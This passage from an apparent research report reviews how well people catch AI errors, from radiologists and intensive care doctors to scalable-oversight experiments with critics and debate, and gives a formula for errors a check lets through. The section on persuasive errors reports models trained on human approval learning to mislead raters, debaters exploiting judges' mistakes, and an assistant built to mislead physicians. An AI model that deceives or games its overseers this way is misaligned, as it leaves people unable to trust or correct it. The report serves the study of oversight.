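| Deleting the AI's result | Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Needless scans 80.5% instead of 86.0% | No record for later investigation |
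| Requiring a reason | Proposed by Fogliato and colleagues | Unknown for specialists | Extra effort, which may discourage corrections |

Ratings rank first because a randomised trial with planted errors found a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Bare probabilities rank lower because a much larger group of radiologists gained nothing from them on average. Withholding advice ranks above having experts answer before they see the AI's advice because it was tested in a much larger experiment. Answering first is easier to adopt, though, because a hospital could introduce it immediately but could not build the filter that Jabbour's team used. Neither withholding wrong advice nor deleting the AI's result fully restored the accuracy that the same experts had achieved with no AI.

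## Simulated wards and routine practice

Specialists resisted wrong advice far better in a simulated intensive care ward than radiologists did in most of the mammography experiments. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, 38 doctors treated six patients each and said they would stop 83% of the AI's 76 unsafe doses and 29% of its 152 safe doses.

After the doctors had seen the AI's recommendation and prescribed a second time, the researchers asked them whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This is a narrower test than asking whether they agree, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop. It is close to the decision an engineer makes when approving or blocking an AI agent's action.

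Doctors could also ask for a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. If we count those requests as catches, the doctors caught 92% of the unsafe doses and missed about six. The paper's abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe doses, but the 29% leaves out requests for help, which doctors made in 36% of cases with safe advice. A fair comparison leaves those requests out of both figures, which gives 83% for unsafe doses and 29% for safe ones.

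Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. They stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses on their own, but slightly more when requests for help were included. Both of those differences could be due to chance. Still, being able to ask a colleague may make up for some inexperience, and readers in most imaging experiments didn't have that option.

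The doctors also largely resisted pressure from a person. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

### Rejected doses that still had an influence

The doctors' own prescriptions are less reassuring, because Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. The average dose of the drug that raises blood pressure shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Before seeing any advice, a typical doctor's dose was about 0.04 from the group's average, so the shift after unsafe advice was about twice the ordinary disagreement between doctors.

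Unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally prescribe, so giving them even a little weight shifted the prescription a lot. Fluid doses showed the opposite pattern, moving by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose. But a hospital that counted only how often doctors stopped the AI would miss any harm from the doses they prescribed instead.

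### Why the doctors caught so many

The unsafe doses were extreme. In one case, the AI recommended a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Many more doctors might have missed an overdose half as large.

The doctors also had time to think, taking about five and a half minutes per patient with no other patients waiting. They chose a dose before seeing the AI's. Answering first weakened the AI's influence in the experiment with veterinary radiologists, and here it gave every doctor a figure to compare with the AI's. The researchers then asked directly whether the doctor would stop the dose, a question nobody on a busy ward is likely to ask.

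They had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, on new patients. Doctors would probably be less suspicious of a product their hospital had bought and used for a year. The doctors stopped 29% of the safe doses, perhaps partly because of this wariness. They may also have disagreed with the doses themselves, since there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis and the doctors' first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

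That much caution would be hard to sustain with a better system. If 1 in 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the experiment would stop about 8 unsafe doses and 287 safe ones out of every 1,000 recommendations. Because nearly all their interventions would be against safe advice, they might reasonably start to intervene less.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often the doctors' gaze paused on each part of the room. Their gaze paused on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The doctors evidently noticed something unusual.

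The screen also showed four explanations. One gave how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted effect of the dose on the patient's risk of death. A third listed the five most important pieces of patient data, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. If explanations help doctors catch errors, we might expect them to study the explanations more closely when a dose looks wrong.

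Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Pauses on an explanation averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That increase of a quarter could be due to chance, but the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a real difference. The result doesn't show that doctors ignored the explanations when they most needed them. The doctors may also not have needed them, since an intensive care doctor can recognise an extreme dose without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

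The doctors didn't look back at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after unsafe advice either. They had just examined all three, so they may have remembered what they needed. Afterwards they rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of the four types were unrelated to how much they had looked at each type.

### Whether laboratory studies exaggerate the effect

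Experts may resist wrong advice well when the work resembles their own job, and most experiments may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for this. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field.

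Many of the studies that did find it had tested people with little reason to try hard. Five recruited online crowd workers, who get paid per task and do best by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave experts work that wasn't part of their job, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These groups add up to more than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

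The pattern is plausible, but a count of studies is weak evidence for it. A small study can fail to find a bias that exists, and the studies differed in how hard the tasks were and how the AI failed. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition. They also report that people rely on AI most in borderline cases, where the evidence conflicts, but an extreme dose of a familiar drug is far from borderline.

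The argument also doesn't fit the image studies well, since wrong advice misled many of Dratsch's and Taib's radiologists even though they were doing a task from their own specialty. But those radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and real responsibility might have made them more careful. Working in a hospital could also make people less careful, because staff are busier there and have seen the system be right hundreds of times. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to study systems in routine use.

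### Older detection software in mammography

Long before current AI, radiologists checked mammograms with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots for them to consider. US regulators first approved it for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of the country's mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

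Fenton, Taplin, Carney and their colleagues reported in 2007 that computer-aided detection software seemed to do more harm than good. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which used the software (*Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, Contemporary OB/GYN, 2007). Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the software was introduced and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for every additional cancer diagnosed because of the software, 156 women were wrongly called back and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

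Film mammograms and early software could explain some of this, but a later study of digital mammograms was also discouraging. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, drew on more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that the software improved no measure of accuracy and may have led radiologists to miss cancers.

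*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, an English trial of 31,057 women, was more favourable to the software. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. This suggests the software helped about as much as a second reader, which is hard to reconcile with the American results. The English trial had the advantage of random assignment, whereas the American studies compared mammograms from ordinary practice, where readers and patients may have differed in other ways.

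### The Swedish screening trial

Newer AI has done better. The Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, mentioned earlier for its higher cancer detection, has since reported how many cancers screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

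There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

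This is strong evidence that women did at least as well under the new arrangement as a whole. But besides changing what radiologists saw, the software assigned each mammogram to one reader or two, so a cancer it wrongly rated as low-risk would have had fewer people looking for it. Sensitivity rose, so any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

### Why field data rarely give a catch rate

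Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and the software flags 85 of them. Radiologists using it find 80 of the 100 cancers. They might have confirmed 77 of the flagged cancers and caught 3 of the 15 that the software missed, a catch rate of 20%. Or they might have confirmed 70 and caught 10, a catch rate of 67%. Sensitivity is 80% either way, so a screening programme that reports only sensitivity doesn't show how often its radiologists catch cancers the software missed.

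To separate the two, a hospital would need the software's output, the radiologist's decision and the correct answer for every case. It can log the first two, but the correct answer is harder to get because nobody orders a biopsy when the software and the radiologist both classify a mammogram as normal. Some missed cancers are diagnosed later as interval cancers, of which the Swedish trial's AI group had about 82. Each could be one that both the software and the radiologist missed, one that the software flagged and the radiologist dismissed, or one that grew after the screening. Someone would have to review each mammogram and the software's original score to find out which.

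Even complete records of this kind wouldn't show how often the advice changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, because radiologists in routine practice usually don't record what they would have decided without it. Better software also makes fewer errors, so a hospital has to wait longer to collect enough of them to study. A field trial can therefore justify using a system without showing that the person who checks it is reliable.

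### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A checker also needs to be able to do the task without help. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully will miss more of what the software misses. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a decline in unaided performance at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

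The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) on days without it. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

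But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients, or rushing. The researchers couldn't check for rushing because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they do most of their searching.

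With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although this difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the figure should have risen. The doctors' own performance may have fallen by more than the AI could add, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection on all days.

It also seems early for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to have lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues discount any general drift over time, arguing that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much over a few months, but that argument counts equally against a rapid loss of skill. Their other suggestion, that doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI, fits the timing better. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was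 almost unchanged at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors' adenoma detection without the software did not decline over three years at a single centre. The study compared 4,712 patients, half examined with the software and half without, matched on other characteristics. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept up a higher rate. Matching may not have made the groups equivalent, since doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients examined without the software and 16 examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attributed this to unmeasured differences between the patients, reasoning that the cancers were too large for the software to have made much difference.

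The evidence for deskilling is therefore mixed. If it does occur, it would also bias trials of AI assistance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that when doctors in a trial use AI on some patients and not on others, regular use may lower their unaided results. The trial would then overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors' unaided results would be worse than if they had not used it regularly.

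### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors in routine practice also face lawsuits, which no reader study can fully reproduce. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a news report from November, describes research on this by Michael Bernstein's team, which also ran the experiment on deleting AI results. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

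| What jurors heard about AI | Jurors who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung case, 79% of mock jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. They had read only a summary, and a real jury might decide differently. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can matter even without a trial.

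These attitudes give a radiologist reasons to agree with the AI whatever it reports. Suppose it flags a bleed that the radiologist believes is a false alarm. Nothing happens if the radiologist dismisses the flag and is right, but if the radiologist is wrong, the chance of losing a lawsuit is 73%, compared with 56% if no AI had been used. Ordering another scan avoids that risk, and the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost. When the AI reports nothing, jurors are more forgiving of a miss, so the radiologist has slightly less legal reason to keep looking.

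The jury experiments don't measure how doctors respond to this. In Bernstein's earlier experiment, radiologists ordered only slightly fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's results would be deleted, but they faced no real legal risk.

Changes in procedure may lower radiologists' legal risk. When jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes, fewer of them ruled against the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The extra look may have mattered more to jurors than the order, since no radiologist in the experiment looked twice after the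 flag. Either way, hospitals could give doctors some legal protection by having them record their own reading first, though this adds work.

Legal researchers who surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI treatment advice concluded that doctors who accept it are probably safer from lawsuits than many assume, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who wrongly rejected good advice would give doctors overseeing AI even more reason to agree with it.

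## Experiments on human checking in AI alignment research

Doctors mostly check software on tasks they could do themselves. Alignment researchers have mostly studied people checking language models on questions the checkers would struggle to answer alone, because developers expect to face the same difficulty as models improve. In many of these experiments, the checker also gets help from another AI or a copy of the same one, and that help can be wrong too.

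### The first experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked contractors from a data-labelling company to answer difficult multiple-choice questions by chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read it. The researchers wanted people who couldn't do the task alone, so they excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without help.

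The remaining participants answered 57.2% of exam questions correctly on their own and 75.4% with the model, which scored at most 65.6% by itself. On the stories, they scored 48.6% on their own and 76.8% with the model, which scored 66.9% by itself. Person and model together did better than either alone, which was encouraging. But participants saw the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't happen in real oversight. And when the four participants' combined answer to an exam question reached the maximum confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

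Another approach is to have a model point out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers to find flaws in short summaries, with no time limit. The labellers weren't specialists, but the task mainly required careful reading. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Labellers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they saw eight AI-written critiques.

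Some critiques described flaws that weren't there. About 29% of the critiques that labellers submitted with the AI's help were invalid, compared with 27% of those they wrote alone. But labellers submitted more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports the early experiment closest to specialist work. The reviewers were contractors who also helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code, still caught substantially more planted bugs than they did. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library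 involved.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments covered more real problems than those who worked alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than unaided contractors did. They didn't cover more real problems than CriticGPT did alone, so they contributed mainly by removing its false alarms.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with 21 human judges, who answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a language model that could read the story argued for opposite answers. They could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate. The judges were non-experts only because the researchers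 had withheld the story, so the experiment shows that debate can make up for missing information, but not whether it can make up for a lack of ability.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that Bowman's participants had done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This would fit participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, but the evidence is only suggestive because people also talk longer about harder questions. That strategy would stop working once a model knew everything its checkers knew.

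In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. An AI model answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could ask the model anything.

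Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. This rate overstates how well they checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. In another 12, the participant made a mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. Only 40 of the 192 participants (21%) reached the correct answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

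Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer, and they did better when it was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison for cases where the model was wrong, and the overall difference was too small to count as evidence of a benefit.

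#### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes may be too short, and people recruited online may not try very hard. Recchia and colleagues therefore hired 106 freelancers for a second experiment and paid them at least $17.50 per question. Each freelancer answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

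The freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and neither group beat the model. Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on its list would probably point a non-expert towards the correct answer. But often less than half of the list was useful, so the other items may have wasted the freelancers' time.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A person who starts from the model's answer may search for what it mentions and notice mainly what supports it. The result may therefore not be an independent check, though a supervisor who saw 20 minutes of diligent searching would probably take it as one.

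### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a kind of help that worked better. People recruited online, who weren't trained fact-checkers, judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They rated about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time on average. An AI that searched the web and gave its own verdict was right 87.7% of the time.

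The AI was much less accurate when it wasn't confident. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better if the AI's verdict was right and no worse if it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Since the other sentences still had the AI's verdict, the gain on the 280 that people checked was about 14 percentage points.

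This arrangement still left most of the AI's mistakes unchecked. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident and nobody reviewed its verdict. As people became better at the task, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the versions that pushed an answer made them less accurate. An organisation that tests an assistant only once, with new staff, may therefore keep using it after it has started to make their work less accurate.

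### Debate with judges who start out wrong

Judges often have an opinion before a debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied how such judges respond to debate. They recruited 507 people without relevant expertise and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single AI adviser, and then chose again.

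Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but the debate group started with more mistakes to correct. The final scores were about nine points apart, with fewer than 100 judges in each group, so that difference could be due to chance. The debate group's final score was also not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

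Combining several judges' answers helped more. When the researchers gave confident answers more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Having judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges (78.5% compared with 70.1%). In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models gained little or got worse.

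Among judgements made with at least 75% confidence after a debate, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% for Carro and colleagues' judges. The tasks differed in many ways, but verified quotations probably account for some of the gap. Khan's judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story, while Carro's had only the debaters' arguments.

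### Specialists reviewing research

Specialists who review research face the further problem that often nobody has an answer key. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists with PhD-level training assessed the output of 280 runs of AI-assisted research. They used the same written criteria and didn't know which version of the system had produced each result. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but they still disagreed about some of the work. If one reviewer approves a study that the other two reject, that reviewer may have missed an error or may be the only one who is right.

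AI can also help with this kind of review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI-written and human-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The strengths of the AI reviews included statistical rigour and inspection of the papers' source code. Their weaknesses included unrealistic demands, ignorance of a field's norms and complaints that a paper had left out something it explicitly stated. An editor can dismiss that last kind of complaint by finding the passage, but a mistaken complaint about a field's norms is harder to dismiss without knowing the field.

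### How the experiments compare with the medical ones

| | Medical experiments | Alignment experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | Biopsy, follow-up or a panel of specialists | Exam keys, source texts, planted flaws or careful human ratings |
| Checker's skill | Usually trained for the task and often right unaided | Mostly non-experts, though McAleese and colleagues used experienced programmers |
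| Time per case | From 10 seconds for an image patch to about 12 minutes for a written case | From about 2 minutes for a sentence to about 50 minutes for a program |
| Share of wrong AI output | Usually a quarter to a half | 12% for Jain and colleagues' assistant, 25% for Recchia and colleagues' models, half for single advisers in the debate experiments |
| Help for the checker | Usually only the system's own explanation | Often critiques, opposing arguments or evidence from an AI |

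The most important difference is in skill. Many doctors gave up answers they had already got right, whereas most of the alignment judges could not have answered reliably alone, so the judges' failures are weaker evidence about specialists. Those failures may still be a fair guide to some specialist work in the future, because an engineer who reviews a program too complex to follow is in much the same position as a layperson with a question about contract law.

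More time seems to help checkers less than we might hope. The freelancers in Recchia's study had far longer than a radiologist gets for a mammogram, and they still didn't beat the model they were checking. A hospital or AI company that gives its checkers more time should test whether they catch more errors, rather than assume they do.

The share of wrong answers also affects which method looks best. The single advisers in the debate experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would have scored 50%, which is easy for debate to beat. A judge who always agreed with Recchia's models would have scored 75%, and nobody in those experiments did better on average. When a system is usually right, debate has to beat simply agreeing with it, which is much harder.

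### Whether AI help makes checkers more independent

A second AI, acting as a critic, can raise objections that the first one leaves out. Confirming that a program fails on an empty file is usually easier than discovering the problem, so a person might catch errors with a critic's help that they would never have found alone. The gains in Saunders's and McAleese's experiments support this argument, as does Recchia's finding that participants resisted wrong answers better after reading arguments for both sides.

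The argument against giving checkers an AI critic is that the critic can also be wrong, so they have to judge its output as well as the work itself. They may reject correct work if the critic invents a flaw, or stop looking if it finds nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that recommends giving human raters AI assistance, warns that a persuasive explanation might lead them to defer to the AI every time.

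McAleese's reviewers show how this could happen, because they often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. If a reviewer and a critic would each catch half of all bugs, independently of each other, together they would miss only a quarter. But if the reviewer considers only what the critic has flagged, the pair will miss at least half.

The two AIs may also miss the same errors. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and criticise them, the debaters in each of Khan's and Carro's experiments were copies of one model, and Recchia's freelancers got both the answer and the checklist from GPT-4. A model that lacks a fact can't use it to criticise its own answer. McAleese and colleagues caution that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which training could then reinforce.

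AI help seems most likely to preserve a checker's independence when it provides evidence without a verdict and the checker can verify that evidence. Jain's search results and Khan's quotations did this. Critiques can do it too, if they point to a particular line or passage and the checker knows enough to judge it, but the checker still has to search for problems that the critic didn't mention.

### Errors that persuade

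Most AI mistakes in the medical experiments were accidental or planted. Software that overlooks a tumour doesn't do so because a radiologist would overlook it too. But when a model is trained on human approval, people's reactions help determine which errors remain, so the errors they miss are more likely to stay.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Raters catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. Raters will catch about 12 or 13 of these 45, so their catch rate falls from 55% to 28%. Fewer errors get past the raters than before, but the raters are much less useful as a check on the remaining errors.

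In that example, training only removes errors, but training could also teach a model to present its remaining errors more convincingly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, while barely improving the model's accuracy.

Debate is meant to counter this problem. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when shown the most persuasive arguments from a single adviser, but more accurate when shown the most persuasive arguments from both sides of a debate. This is promising, but the debaters had verified quotations, and the researchers selected among a model's outputs without training it further.

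Training models through debate has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, debate training made models less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. Theoretical work suggests that a dishonest debater could win if judges consistently make the same mistake, and that a varied group of judges might reduce this risk.

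A checker's usual methods may fail against errors that go unnoticed because they are persuasive. Many of Recchia's successful participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that was wrong but consistent, or one that deceived people competently. Specialist knowledge may not be enough either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that physicians made far more harmful decisions with an assistant meant to mislead them. Experience gave no clear protection, and most of the physicians who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual.

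Organisations that test their checkers with randomly chosen mistakes will probably overestimate how often those checkers catch mistakes. A harder test would use mistakes that have already got past someone. McAleese and colleagues did something similar when they asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

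## How many errors a human check lets through

A catch rate is easier to interpret as a number of errors. Suppose a system produces N outputs and a share *e* of them are wrong. A checker rejects a share *c* of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct ones (the false override rate). If the checker always replaces a rejected wrong output with a right one, then:

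errors left = N[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The first term counts the errors the checker misses, and the second counts the errors the checker adds.

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a checker who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 40% lets 30 through. Both rates are plausible, since the intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, while even Dratsch's most experienced radiologists correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. If each checker also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors, leaving 29 after the first checker and 49 after the second, only one fewer than with no check.

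Even that result holds only if the checker corrects every error they catch. If the second checker's replacements are right only four times in five, 34 of the original errors remain uncorrected, and the total rises to 53.

### When a check adds more errors than it removes

A check breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds:

*ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*

With 5% of outputs wrong and a false override rate of 2%, a check reduces errors only if the checker catches more than 38% of them. If developers improve the system until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, 1,000 outputs will contain 10 errors, and the same checker will spoil about 20 of the 990 correct ones. Even a checker who caught all 10 errors would leave about 20, twice as many as with no check. To break even with a 40% catch rate, the checker could spoil no more than about 4 correct outputs in 1,000.

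A human checker is therefore harder to justify by this measure when the model is better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The checker may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since people tend to notice fewer failures in a more reliable system, according to research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

*EduPanel* (2026) is one of the few experiments to report how often checkers disagree with an AI when it is wrong and when it is right. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with, their check would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than 18% of the time. With 50 wrong ratings in 1,000, they would have left 28 errors in place and made 95 correct ratings wrong.

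Like Gaube's radiologists, these experts often had doubts that their final answers didn't show. They seldom acted on their disagreement, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

#### Errors that cost more than others

The formula gives every error the same weight, but a missed cancer is usually more serious than a needless second scan. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false override, the check's benefit equals its harm when *kec* = (1 − *e*)*f*. With 1% of outputs wrong (*e*), a 40% catch rate (*c*) and a 2% false override rate (*f*), *k* is about 5. A hospital could reasonably keep that checker if it considered a missed error more than five times as bad as a false override, even though the checker raises the total number of errors.

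#### Suspicion and skill

A manager might try to improve a weak checker by asking for more suspicion. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise, predicts what would happen. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. The theory separates a checker's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called *d′*, from their general readiness to object. In this report's notation:

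*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A checker with a 40% catch rate and a 2% false override rate has a *d′* of 1.8. If that checker becomes suspicious enough to catch 80% of errors without getting better at recognising them, the false override rate rises to about 17%. The checker then misses 10 errors but introduces about 160 new ones by overriding correct advice.

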